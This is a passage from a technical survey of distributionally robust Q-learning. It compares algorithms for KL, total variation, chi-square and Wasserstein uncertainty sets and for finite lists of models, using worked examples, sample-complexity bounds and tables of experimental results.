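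Dropping the error term leaves a formula that contains only the mean and standard deviation of the next-state values under the nominal kernel. In the running example, with mean 7.2 and standard deviation 3.6, it compares with the exact KL value as follows:

| Radius δ | Exact value | Approximation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 6.683 | 6.691 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 6.026 | 6.062 | 0.036 |
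| 0.1 | 5.524 | 5.590 | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 4.809 | 4.923 | 0.114 |

The difference grows roughly in proportion to δ. The paper bounds it by δ times the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. In this example the bound is at least 0.1 at δ = 0.01 and at least 2 at δ = 0.2, so the actual error is at most a twelfth of the bound. Over the whole decision process, the bound on the error in the Q-function is γ/(1 − γ) times this bound.

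The approximation is too high in this example because the next-state values have a long tail on the low side, which the standard deviation doesn't fully capture. The error becomes serious with rare disasters. For the one-in-a-million disaster in the previous section, the approximation corresponds to the disaster's probability rising to only 0.045% at a KL radius of 0.1, instead of 1.2%.

The formula equals the chi-square worst-case value at radius 2δ, as long as no probability reaches zero. A method based on it therefore provides chi-square protection, which is close to KL protection only when the radius is small and no important outcome is very rare. DRQ with k = 2 and radius δ targets the same value.

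### Tracking two moments

The standard deviation is still a nonlinear function of the nominal distribution, so a single observation can't estimate it without bias. It depends on two plain averages, however, the mean of the next-state values and the mean of their squares. The paper's algorithm, Mean-Variance Stochastic Approximation (MVSA), stores running estimates m and g of these averages for every pair. In each round it

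1. moves every Q(s,a) towards r + γ(m − √(2δ) √(g − m² + ε)) with a small step size;
2. draws one next state s′ per pair from a simulator;
3. moves m towards V(s′) and g towards V(s′)² with a larger step size.

In the running example, m approaches 7.2 and g approaches 64.8, and the square root of 64.8 − 7.2² is 3.6. The small constant ε, for example 10⁻⁶, keeps the root smooth where the next state is certain. MVSA needs two speeds instead of DRQ's three because the formula involves no maximisation.

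The theory requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) to be below 1, which ensures that the approximate Bellman operator is a contraction. At γ = 0.9 this limits δ to about 0.006, which can lower the expected next-state value by only a ninth of a standard deviation. At γ = 0.7 the limit is about 0.09. In an inventory problem with radii up to 0.5 and discount factors of 0.7 and 0.9, the approximation error kept growing roughly linearly well beyond these limits, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

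### What the central limit theorem adds

MVSA converges to the fixed point of the approximate operator with probability 1. If every state also has a unique best action, a central limit theorem holds, meaning that the error in the Q-table after n rounds, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution. The paper gives the covariance of this distribution explicitly.

The theorem shows that the error shrinks as 1/√n, which is the usual rate for averages and faster than the n^(−1/3) that Yang and colleagues prove for the penalised problem. The running estimates m and g converge more slowly because their step size is larger. The Q-table smooths out their fluctuations over many rounds, so it keeps the faster rate. DRQ has a similar design, so a comparable rate is plausible, but Liang and colleagues don't prove one.

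A known covariance also allows confidence intervals around the learned values, for example to judge whether one action is really better than another. The inventory experiment tested this with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, just outside the theoretical limit. The fitted exponent of n was −0.49, close to the predicted −0.5. After 20,000 rounds, the theoretical 95% region for two Q-values contained the estimates from 92.8% of 1,000 independent runs.

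These intervals have two limitations. The covariance depends on properties of the nominal kernel that the learner would have to estimate, and the paper leaves open how MVSA could do so within its own updates. The intervals are also centred on the approximate Q-function, which differs from the exact KL Q-function by an amount of order δ. With enough data, the intervals become narrower than this difference and exclude the exact value.

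MVSA uses one next state at a time for each pair, so the same updates could run along a trajectory. However, the theorem assumes a simulator that samples every pair in each round. According to the paper, extending it to a single trajectory should be technically difficult but possible. For total variation sets, resampling the next state guarantees much faster convergence on a single trajectory, without a dual variable.

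## Total variation sets: resampling the next state

For total variation sets, a learner can turn each observed next state into a sample from the worst-case distribution. The worst distribution in a total variation set of radius σ moves probability σ from the highest-value next states to the lowest-value state. Jiao and Li (March 2025, revised October 2026) imitate this by sometimes replacing the observed next state with the lowest-value state, and otherwise leave the Q-learning update unchanged.

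### Redirecting the best outcomes

The rule needs a threshold τ for each state-action pair. Next states worth more than τ must have a total probability below σ, and next states worth at least τ must have a total probability of σ or more. After observing s′, the learner

- keeps s′ if V(s′) is below τ;
- replaces s′ with the lowest-value state if V(s′) is above τ;
- replaces s′ with probability p if V(s′) equals τ, where p = (σ − probability of values above τ) / (probability of the value τ).

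In the running example, the next-state values 10, 4 and 0 have nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At σ = 0.2 the threshold is 10, because the best next state has value 10 and its probability of 0.6 exceeds σ. When the learner samples that state, it therefore has a 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 chance of replacing it with the worst one. The probabilities of 10, 4 and 0 become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which is exactly the worst-case distribution, and the average value is 5.2. At σ = 0.7 the threshold would be 4, and the learner would replace every 10 and a third of the 4s, for an average of 0.8.

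With a contamination set, the learner could also replace observed next states, but it would replace each with probability R, whatever its value. In both cases, the removed probability goes to a state that the learner can identify from its own table.

### Finding the threshold by counting

The learner doesn't know the nominal probabilities, so it has to estimate τ and p. If it relied on a single estimated threshold, a tiny error in that threshold could cause a large error in the target. In the running example, the probability of exceeding the threshold jumps at 10. With a threshold of 9.99, the learner would replace every 10 and get an average of 1.2, while with 10.01 it would replace nothing and get 7.2.

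Jiao and Li instead store a lower threshold, an upper threshold and one probability for each state-action pair. The learner keeps next states worth no more than the lower threshold and replaces those worth more than the upper one. It replaces those in between at random, using the stored probability, which it chooses so that the total probability of replacement is σ. If the interval contains several values, the learner may replace the wrong states, but the error is small because the values are nearly equal.

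The learner finds the interval by bisection. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the search starts with the interval from −0.1 to 10. The learner counts how often the next-state value exceeds the midpoint over a fixed number N of visits to the pair. The midpoint becomes the lower threshold if the frequency is at least σ, and the upper threshold if it is at most σ. Then the learner resets the counter and repeats with the new midpoint.

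In the running example, the first midpoint is 4.95. About 60% of the observations exceed it, so it becomes the new lower threshold. After ten halvings, the interval runs from 9.99 to 10. The estimated probability of exceeding the lower threshold is about 0.6, and no observation exceeds the upper one, so the replacement probability is about 0.2/0.6.

The remaining error comes from the counts. If the last frequency were 0.57 instead of 0.6, the learner would replace the best state with probability 0.35 and the average would be 5.09. This bias shrinks as 1/√N, so it becomes harmless if N grows with the length of the run.

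The threshold equals the cap τ in the TV dual form. This suggests a simpler target, r + γ[min(V(s′), τ) − σ(τ − min V)], which is also unbiased when τ is correct. This target changes only gradually with τ, so a single threshold would be enough. Its next-state part averages 5.16 at τ = 9.9. At τ = 10, that part has a variance of 12.96, compared with 17.76 for the resampled value. However, Jiao and Li's theorem covers only resampling. Resampling is attractive for the analysis partly because the update always uses the value of an actual state, as in ordinary Q-learning.

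### Why the update uses an older value function

The right thresholds depend on the value function, which changes as the learner learns. If the table moved during the bisection, the counts would mix comparisons from different value functions. Jiao and Li therefore divide the run into stages and save a copy of the value function at the end of each. In stage 5, for example, the learner

1. updates the Q-table using the value function from the end of stage 3, with the thresholds and probabilities that it fitted to this function in stage 4;
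2. fits new thresholds and probabilities to the value function from the end of stage 4, for use in stage 6.

Each observed transition serves both purposes.

Thresholds are reliable only for the value function they were fitted to, so using older thresholds with the latest value function would not work. Suppose the learner has fitted the interval from 9.99 to 10, and the value of the best state then rises to 10.5. That value is now above the upper threshold, so the learner replaces the state every time. The average falls to 1.2, although the correct worst case has risen to 5.4.

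The delay also helps the proof, because the value function and thresholds used in a stage are fixed before that stage's observations arrive. For each pair, the resampled next states are then independent draws from one distribution, so standard bounds for averages apply.

The drawback is that the error shrinks by a factor of γ only once every two stages, because each stage builds on the value function from two stages earlier. At γ = 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, the schedule has about 150 stages (with a constant of 32 in the formula for their number).

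The first stage of the schedule also takes more than a third of every run. In a problem with 1,000 state-action pairs and the settings above, it would take about nine tenths of the steps in a run long enough for the theorem to apply. Yet the first two stages both use a value function of zero, so their targets contain only the immediate reward, which the paper assumes the learner knows. The long first stage affects only the constant in the bound, but a practical version would presumably shorten it.

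### What the theorem guarantees on a single trajectory

With high probability, every entry of the final Q-table is within ε of the optimal robust value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of steps that suffices is

1/(μ_min ε² (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ}) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ))

where μ_min is again the minimum occupancy and t_mix the mixing time. The theorem holds for any radius σ between 0 and 1. With a simulator, SA replaces 1/μ_min in the first term and the second term disappears.

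This assumes that the behaviour policy produces a uniformly ergodic chain, the discount factor is at least ½, and the rewards are deterministic, known and between 0 and 1. The learner also has to fix the total number of steps in advance. The step sizes and the number of visits per halving depend on μ_min, which a learner normally doesn't know.

With 1,000 equally visited pairs, γ = 0.9, σ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and a mixing time of 100, the first term is 5 × 10⁸ steps and the second is 10⁶. The corresponding figures were 10¹⁰ for contamination sets and at least 10⁴⁵ for the penalised chi-square problem. The error shrinks with the number of steps t as t^(−1/2), faster than the t^(−1/3) rate for the penalised problem.

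These figures show how the requirement scales, but they can't be used to decide how long to train. The theorem also multiplies the first term by several logarithms, which together increase it more than a millionfold at these settings. The paper's main text contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how many samples the algorithm needs in practice or how it compares with a simple method such as DRQ.

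Memory grows as SA. The learner stores about eleven numbers per pair, including the counters for the bisection, plus three value functions.

### The model-based benchmark

The best possible sample requirement for TV sets is known up to logarithms. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple model-based method that draws the same number of next states for every pair from a simulator. For TV sets, the total number of samples that suffices is

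SA/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²)

They also proved that no method can do substantially better on every problem. Earlier model-based bounds were much weaker. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) gave a TV bound that grew with S² instead of S and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, and a bound for KL sets that grew exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

The following table leaves out the common factor SA/ε², constants and logarithms. The last column uses γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2.

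| Method with a simulator | Problem | Memory | Remaining factor | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based | ordinary | S²A | 1/(1 − γ)³ | 1,000 |
| Model-based | TV | S²A | 1/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ}) | 500 |
| Q-learning | ordinary | SA | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ | 10,000 |
| Q-learning with resampling | TV | SA | 1/((1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ}) | 5,000 |
| Capped multilevel Q-learning | TV | SA | 1/(1 − γ)⁵ | 100,000 |

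The resampling bound is 20 times smaller than the multilevel bound and 10 times larger than the model-based one. The factor of 10 is 1/(1 − γ), and it also separates Q-learning from model-based methods in the ordinary problem. For that problem, Gen Li and colleagues proved that the factor is unavoidable with the standard Q-learning update, and Jiao and Li conjecture that the same is true for robust Q-learning. Variance reduction removes the factor in the ordinary problem, and Jiao and Li suggest trying it in the robust one.

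The comparison with the model-based method is inexact because Shi and colleagues bound how far the learned policy's robust value falls short of the optimum, whereas Jiao and Li bound the error in the Q-table. A table with errors of up to ε can lead to a policy that loses up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The loss is often much smaller, but the theorem for resampling doesn't rule out one this large.

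### Why robustness can reduce the number of samples

Neither TV bound is larger than its ordinary counterpart, and both are smaller when σ exceeds 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the model-based requirement is 20 times smaller than for ordinary learning.

The reason is that the robust values of different states lie closer together. In a TV set, nature can always send the process to the lowest-value state with probability σ. Let M be the highest robust value of any state and m the lowest, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then

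M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − σ)M + σm]

Since m is at least γm, subtracting m from both sides gives M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). At γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, robust values can differ by at most 3.6, while ordinary values can differ by up to 10. The running example's range of 10 would therefore require larger rewards. Shi and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, 1/(γ max{1 − γ, σ}), for the robust values of any policy.

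For example, suppose one state gives a reward of 1 at every step, another gives 0, and the process never leaves either state under the nominal kernel. Their ordinary values are 10 and 0. Within a TV set of radius 0.2, the worst-case kernel moves the process from the first state to the second with probability 0.2 at every step, which lowers the first state's value to 3.6.

A smaller range means less noise, because an unlucky sample can't change the estimated next-state value by as much. In the analysis by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples needed per pair is proportional to

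range of the values / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

In the ordinary problem the range can be 1/(1 − γ), which gives the familiar factor of 1/(1 − γ)³. In the TV problem the range is of order 1/σ once σ exceeds 1 − γ. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² remains, because errors in individual updates still add up over the horizon.

So the robust problem is easier partly because the choice of policy matters less. When nature can regularly move the process to the worst state, a good long-term plan has less advantage over a poor one. The learner needs fewer samples to find the robust optimum, but those samples wouldn't be enough to find the best policy for the nominal environment.

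### The lower bound for TV sets

To prove that the model-based method is close to optimal, Shi and colleagues constructed two decision processes that are hard to tell apart. One state gives a reward of 0 at every step, and another gives a reward of 1. In the first state, one action reaches the rewarding state with a probability p slightly above max{1 − γ, σ}, and a second action reaches it with slightly lower probability p − Δ. The two processes differ only in which action is better.

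Telling apart two such probabilities that differ by Δ takes roughly p/Δ² samples per action when p is not close to 1. For a wrong choice to cause an error of about ε, Δ must be on the order of (1 − γ) max{1 − γ, σ} ε. At γ = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.002, so the learner needs about 0.2/0.002² = 50,000 samples, ignoring constants. This agrees with the upper bound, 500/ε². With substantially fewer samples, any method has at least a one in eight chance of an error above ε in one of the two processes.

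In hard examples for ordinary learning, the uncertain transitions start in the rewarding state. Shi and colleagues made them start in the unrewarding state because the worst-case kernel puts more weight on low-value states. They also had to adapt p to the radius σ, whereas an earlier lower bound used the same example for every σ and was much weaker for large radii.

Clavier, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Norms*, extended the result from TV sets to sets defined by a general Lp distance between distributions. They found that robust learning can again need fewer samples than ordinary learning, and proved matching upper and lower bounds for (s,a)-rectangular sets. For a single trajectory, Jiao and Li obtain a lower bound for TV sets by replacing SA with 1/μ_min in the bound from Shi and colleagues. Apart from the mixing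 term, the sample complexity of their own algorithm exceeds this lower bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), the same factor as in the simulator setting.

### Chi-square sets can need more samples

Robustness doesn't make learning easier for every uncertainty set. In a chi-square set, nature can only reweight next states that the nominal kernel already reaches. The two states in the example above, which the process never leaves, keep their values of 10 and 0 at any radius, so the range of values need not shrink.

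Chi-square sets can also magnify estimation errors. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step until the process fails, after which there is no reward. If the nominal failure probability is x, the worst-case probability within a chi-square radius of ρ is about x + √(ρx). At ρ = 1, a nominal probability of 0.01% becomes about 1%. With n samples, the typical error in the estimate of x is then 0.01/√n, but the error in the worst-case probability is about 0.5/√n. In an ordinary problem with a true failure probability of 1%, the error would be only 0.1/√n, so the robust learner needs about 25 times as many samples for the same accuracy. A TV set adds σ to the failure probability, which doesn't magnify the error.

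For chi-square sets, Shi and colleagues prove that the model-based method needs at most SA(1 + ρ)/((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) samples. Their lower bound, again leaving out SA/ε², depends on the radius:

| Chi-square radius ρ | Lower bound | Compared with ordinary learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below about 1 − γ | 1/(1 − γ)³ | equal |
| about 1 | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ | larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) |
| above about 1/(1 − γ)³ | ρ | larger, and grows without limit |

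At a radius of about 1, the upper and lower bounds match, so chi-square robust learning is harder there than ordinary learning. Between the last two rows, the lower bound falls and then rises while the upper bound rises steadily, so the true requirement in that range is still unknown.

The growth at large radii comes from rare next states. Nature can make a next state certain if its nominal probability is at least 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 1,000, a disastrous outcome with a nominal probability of one in a thousand can therefore determine the whole value, and the learner needs on the order of a thousand samples to see it once.

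Resampling doesn't work for chi-square sets either. In a total variation set, all the probability that nature removes goes to one state, which the learner can look up. In a chi-square set, nature spreads it over the other next states that the state-action pair can reach, in proportions that depend on their nominal probabilities. In the running example at ρ = 0.2, the worst-case distribution changes some of the 10s into 4s and others into 0s. A learner that has just observed the 10 would need a record of the other possible next states.

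Jiao and Li leave other sets to future work. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) handle chi-square sets differently in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, by rewriting the target, which contains a square root, as an optimisation problem. Like Jiao and Li, they keep the target fixed over blocks of the trajectory, and they prove a finite-time error bound for every discount factor below 1.

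## Wasserstein sets and finite lists of models

Like a total variation set, a Wasserstein set lets nature move probability to any next state, but longer moves use up more of the set's radius. This suits problems where errors in the model shift outcomes to nearby states. With a finite list of models, nature chooses among kernels that the modeller has written down, so no distance is needed.

### Distance as a price

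In the running example, the next-state values 10, 4 and 0 have nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the states one unit apart on a line in that order, the worst-case expected value at radius 0.2 was 6.0. Nature reaches it by moving probability from 10 to 4, which lowers the expected value by 6 per unit of radius, compared with 5 for a move from 10 to 0 and 4 for a move from 4 to 0. Nature adds no probability to the worst state until the radius exceeds 0.6, when the best state has none left.

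The answer depends on the order of the states on the line. If the best state were between the other two, the worst state would be only one unit away from it, and the same radius would give 5.2, as in the TV set. The best and worst states are similarly close for a robot walking along the edge of a drop, where a small misstep can turn the best outcome into the worst.

With a Wasserstein set, the drop can affect the worst case even if the robot never fell in training. If the nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the states keep their original order on the line, a Wasserstein radius of 1 lowers the worst case to 2.4 and puts probability 0.4 on the unseen state. KL and chi-square sets cannot put any probability on that state. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, consider this difference important when the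 nominal kernel comes from historical data and future values may not appear in that data. They add that a KL set can be better when the modeller is confident about which next states are possible.

Wasserstein sets also handle small shifts that affect every outcome. If a robot always lands one centimetre to the left of where the simulator puts it, the Wasserstein distance between the two kernels is one centimetre, but the TV distance can be 1, its maximum, because the simulated and real landing points may not overlap.

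In return, the modeller has to choose the distances. Doubling all of them has the same effect as halving the radius. If a state combines a stock level and a price, their relative scale determines which errors use little of the radius. Neufeld and Sester also allow Wasserstein distances of order q, which raise each distance to the power q and take the q-th root of the total. With q = 2 and radius 0.2, the squared distances may total at most 0.04, and the worst case in the running example is 6.96 instead of 6.0.

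### The Wasserstein update

The algorithm of Neufeld and Sester uses the Wasserstein dual form, in which λ is a price per unit of distance. The reward may depend on the next state, so the quantity that nature lowers is f(y) = r(s,a,y) + γV(y). At each step, for the current pair (s,a), the learner

1. computes f(y) for every state y from the current table;
2. finds the λ that maximises E[min over y of (f(y) + λ d(z,y))] − λρ, where z follows the nominal kernel at (s,a);
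3. observes one next state s′ and moves Q(s,a) towards min over y of (f(y) + λ d(s′,y)) − λρ.

If we leave out the reward and the discount factor, the best λ in the running example is 6, and the three possible observations give targets of 8.8, 2.8 and −1.2, with an expected value of 6.0. For any fixed λ, the dual form is an expectation, so one observation gives an unbiased estimate of it. A poor λ makes the targets too low on average. For example, their expected value is 5.6 at λ = 5.

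However, the learner can't choose λ from the single observation. Choosing the best λ separately for each observed state would give 8.8, 3.2 and 0, for an average of 6.24. This is closer to the truth than the 7.2 that a KL set gives with one sample, but it still overstates the worst-case value.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation because of the inner minimum. For each next state that the nominal kernel can produce, the learner compares all states y. If there are 10,000 states and any state can follow any other, this takes 100 million comparisons for each trial value of λ.

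Neufeld and Sester prove that the table converges to the optimal robust Q-function with probability 1 for any discount factor below 1. The step sizes must meet the same conditions as in ordinary Q-learning, and the theorem gives no convergence rate.

### The nominal kernel as an input

The expectation in step 2 requires the nominal next-state distribution, and the published algorithm lists the nominal kernel among its inputs. The kernel can be estimated from earlier data, but the learner must have it before training starts. The method is therefore not model-free, although it updates the table from one sampled next state at a time.

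This also makes the sampling in step 3 unnecessary. The maximum in step 2 is the exact robust target, 6.0 in the example. The algorithm computes this number to find λ, then replaces it with a noisy estimate. Using the maximum itself would remove the noise without extra computation.

A learner could probably do without the kernel by storing λ for each pair and adjusting it at every visit, as DRQ does with its dual variable. For one observation, the slope of the objective in λ is the distance from s′ to the minimising state y, minus ρ. This slope can be computed without the kernel and can't exceed the largest distance between two states. In the example, the average slope is 0.4 just below λ = 6 and −0.2 above it, so small steps would lead to the right value. Neufeld and Sester's theorem doesn't cover this variant. For the average-reward problem, *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods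 for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles Wasserstein sets using only simulator samples and a capped multilevel estimate.

Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, compare the sampling problem of the Wasserstein method to that of KL methods, which need several next states from the same state-action pair. They add a smoothing term to the Wasserstein distance so that the learner can draw the alternative states y from a distribution the modeller chooses. The uncertainty set then allows only states that this distribution covers, so the modeller again decides which unseen outcomes the set includes.

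*Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise* (Laurière, Neufeld and Park, 2026) uses the same update to control a large population of cooperating agents. Its uncertainty set contains distributions close to the reference distribution of a random shock that affects all agents at once. The expectation in step 2 is then over possible shocks instead of next states, but the learner still needs the reference distribution to compute λ.

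They prove finite-time bounds, but only for discount factors below 1/3, where rewards more than a step or two away hardly count. The noisy target is at least part of the reason for this restriction. It can fall outside the range of the values, as the −1.2 in the example shows, and they bound its magnitude only by three times the largest Q-value. Multiplying by a discount factor below 1/3 keeps the Q-table bounded. The exact worst-case value always lies within the range, so using it as the target would avoid this problem.

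### Coin bets, an inventory and a stock

Neufeld and Sester tested their algorithm on three small problems with a discount factor of 0.45 and 50,000 training steps. In the first, the state is the number of heads among ten coins. The agent bets on whether the next throw will show more or fewer heads, or sits out. A correct bet wins 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. The nominal kernel assumes fair coins. If each coin shows heads with probability p, the Wasserstein distance from the nominal distribution is 10 × |p − 0.5|.

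The table gives the profit over 100,000 rounds. Results for p above 0.5 are almost a mirror image.

| p | Distance from nominal | Ordinary Q-learning | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 35,082 | 9,920 | 2,050 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 22,892 | 13,323 | 4,387 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | −1,567 | 16,491 | 11,091 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −18,438 | 4,554 | 15,201 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | −31,386 | −24,728 | −8,174 | 0 |

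The ordinary policy bets in every state except 5. The radius-0.5 policy bets only with at most two or at least eight heads, and the radius-2 policy never bets. Neufeld and Sester conclude that a larger radius is better when the model has larger errors, because the larger set covers more of the test distributions. But each robust policy does best at distributions well outside its own set. The radius-1 set contains the coins with p from 0.4 to 0.6, yet the ordinary policy earned at least five times as much as the radius-1 policy at p = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

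The set contains distributions much worse than those of biased coins. With three heads showing, a bet on more heads wins with probability 0.83 under the nominal kernel. The worst biased coin within radius 0.5 lowers this to 0.73. Moving probability from four and five heads to exactly three lowers it to 0.48, because narrow wins become ties. The robust policy sits out because of this last distribution, which no set of ten identical coins could produce.

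Neufeld and Sester also bound the cost of robustness when the true kernel lies in the set. With L for how fast the reward changes with distance and K for how fast the true next-state distribution changes from one state-action pair to another, the robust value is below the true optimum by at most

2Lρ(1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

provided that γK is below 1. For the coin game, L is 2 and K is 0, so the bound is about 10.5 times the radius. The gap can't exceed 1.82 in any case, because sitting out guarantees at least 0 and no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.45). The bound is therefore informative only for radii below about 0.17.

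The second problem is the inventory problem that Liu and colleagues used for KL sets. The policy with a Wasserstein radius of 1 had lower costs than the KL policy at all but two settings of the changed demand distribution. The comparison used only one radius for each method, so it doesn't show which kind of set is better.

In the third problem, the agent uses Apple's last five daily returns to predict whether the next will be strongly negative, slightly negative, slightly positive or strongly positive. The past returns in the state are certain, so Neufeld and Sester use a Wasserstein distance that is infinite if they change, which leaves only the newest return uncertain. The robust policy made 27 correct predictions out of 94 (28.72%) and the ordinary one made 22 (23.40%). Random guessing would average 23.5 correct predictions, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the difference may well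 be chance.

### Q-learning with a list of kernels

*Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) replaces the Wasserstein ball with a list of N candidate next-state distributions for each state-action pair. The candidates might come from different estimation methods, past crises or expert judgment. The worst-case next-state value is the lowest of N ordinary expectations, so computing it requires no dual form.

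The learner has one simulator for each model and records how often each next state has occurred under each model. At every step it

1. computes the expected target for the current pair under each model, using the recorded frequencies and the current Q-table;
2. picks the model with the lowest expected target;
3. draws one next state from every simulator and adds all N to the records;
4. makes an ordinary Q-learning update with the next state from the chosen model, and continues from that state.

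The learner has to choose the worst model again at each step because the choice depends on the current table of values. Suppose one model gives the three next states probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the states have values 10, 4 and 0, the means are 5.8 and 5.4, so the second model is worse. If the middle value rises to 6, the means become 6.2 and 6.6, and the first model is worse.

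The learner chooses a model using earlier samples and updates with a new sample, so the target is unbiased for the chosen model. If it chooses the wrong model, the target is too high on average by the difference between that model's mean and the worst model's. This difference is small when the models are hard to tell apart. As it collects more samples, the learner finds the worst model, and Sester and Decker prove that the table converges to the optimal robust Q-function with probability 1 for any discount factor below 1.

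They also state a finite-time bound. With step sizes 1/(t + 1), its main terms shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the least visited state-action pair. One of these terms comes from estimating the kernels and disappears if the kernels are known.

This bound can't be correct as stated. Suppose all rewards are zero and every table entry starts at 1, so the correct values are 0. Each visit then multiplies an entry by about 1 − (1 − γ)/(t + 1), and after n visits the error is roughly n^(−(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.95, the error is still about 0.5 after a million visits, whereas the stated bound is below 0.00003. The example doesn't contradict the convergence theorem. The experiments used larger steps, (1 + t)^(−0.6), for which this problem is much less serious.

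The algorithms need the following information:

| Algorithm | What the learner needs | Learns from samples alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neufeld and Sester, Wasserstein set | the nominal kernel, known or estimated beforehand | no |
| Laurière and colleagues, Wasserstein set for a common shock | the reference distribution of the shock and the effect of each shock on the population | no |
| Sester and Decker, list of models | a simulator for every model | yes |
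| Sester and Decker, version without estimation | every kernel in the list | no |

The list algorithm learns from samples, but its memory use isn't model-free because its records can grow to N × S²A numbers. It also can't learn from a single run of the real system, because that run supplies samples from only one of the models.

### When a list fits better than a ball

Sester and Decker returned to the coin game with a discount factor of 0.95 and a million training steps. One list contained p = 0.5 and 0.6, the other 0.5 and 0.3. They compared these with Wasserstein balls just large enough to contain the same models, which for the second list means a radius of 2. These are the profits over 100,000 rounds:

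| p | Ordinary Q-learning | List 0.5, 0.6 | List 0.5, 0.3 | Ball of radius 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −521 | −4,283 | 21,051 | 16,771 |
| 0.4 | 23,175 | 15,161 | 24,613 | 13,415 |
| 0.5 | 35,244 | 30,484 | 22,998 | 9,925 |
| 0.6 | 23,227 | 29,857 | 11,715 | 13,366 |
| 0.7 | −1,387 | 13,212 | −4,984 | 17,345 |

Each list policy has the highest worst-case result on its own list. Across p = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the policy for the second list earned at least 21,051, while the worst result was 9,925 for the ball policy and a loss of 521 for ordinary Q-learning. The second list's policy lost money at p = 0.7, an error in the direction its list left out, but the ball policy still earned 17,345 there. Sester and Decker recommend a list when the modeller can name a few plausible alternatives, and a ball when the error could go in any direction.

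The ball policy in this comparison doesn't match its stated radius of 2. It bets in six of the eleven states, exactly as the radius-0.5 policy did in the earlier paper, whereas the radius-2 policy there never bet. The earlier result is correct. At radius 2, even the safest bet, on more heads when none are showing, loses with probability 0.52 in the worst case, so never betting is optimal at any discount factor. The experiment therefore understates how cautious the ball makes the agent.

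The other example uses daily returns of seven large US stocks. The agent sees the direction of the last five returns and its own position, and can buy, stay out or sell short. The list contains four models: one estimated from all the data from 2010 to 2021, and one each from the 250-day periods with the highest volatility, the largest rise and the largest fall. The table shows the average reward per trade in three consecutive test periods from 2022 to 2025.

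| Policy | First 299 days | Next 199 days | Last 500 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of four models | 0.0005 | 0.0168 | 0.0069 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, all data | −0.0397 | 0.0469 | 0.0559 |
| Buy and hold | −0.0392 | 0.0989 | 0.1025 |

The robust policy avoided a loss in every period, but barely in the first, when most returns were negative. Its average, weighted by the number of days, was 0.007, compared with 0.025 for ordinary Q-learning and 0.059 for buying and holding. Sester and Decker acknowledge that the approach is better at avoiding losses than at making profits.

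Part of this caution comes from rectangularity, which lets nature choose a different one of the four models for each state and action, although the list suggests that only one is true. Nature can use the falling market when the agent buys and the rising market when the agent sells short. With two models and the 33 state-action pairs of the coin game, it can assemble 2³³ kernels, or about 8.6 billion. The robust policy guards against all of them, and also against every mixture of the listed distributions, because a mixture's expectation can't be lower than the lowest one in the list. A modeller who believes that a single unknown model applies everywhere will find the policy too cautious, and would also want the agent to learn from experience which model is true, but this formulation gives the agent no reason to do so.

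A long enough list can also approximate a ball. Sester and Decker take all distributions in the ball whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, and show that the error in the Q-function shrinks at least as fast as 1/n for Wasserstein distances of order 1. In the running example, which has three states, n = 10 is enough to include the worst distribution (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the list contains at most 66 distributions. With the eleven states of the coin game, it could contain up to 184,756 for n = 10 and about 5 × 10¹³ for n = 100. The approximation is therefore practical only when each action has very few possible next states.

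## Large state spaces, fixed datasets and exploration

Most of the algorithms so far use a table to store at least one number for every state-action pair, which is impossible when a state is a camera image or a robot's full set of joint angles. Learners for such problems instead use a function with far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Each update then changes the values of many states at once, including states the learner has never visited.

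When the state space is too large for a table, robust Q-learning updates that converge in the tabular case can diverge, because the samples come from the nominal kernel while the values belong to the worst-case kernel. Contamination and total variation (TV) sets also require the lowest value over all states, which the learner can no longer find by searching a table.

### Samples from one kernel, values from another

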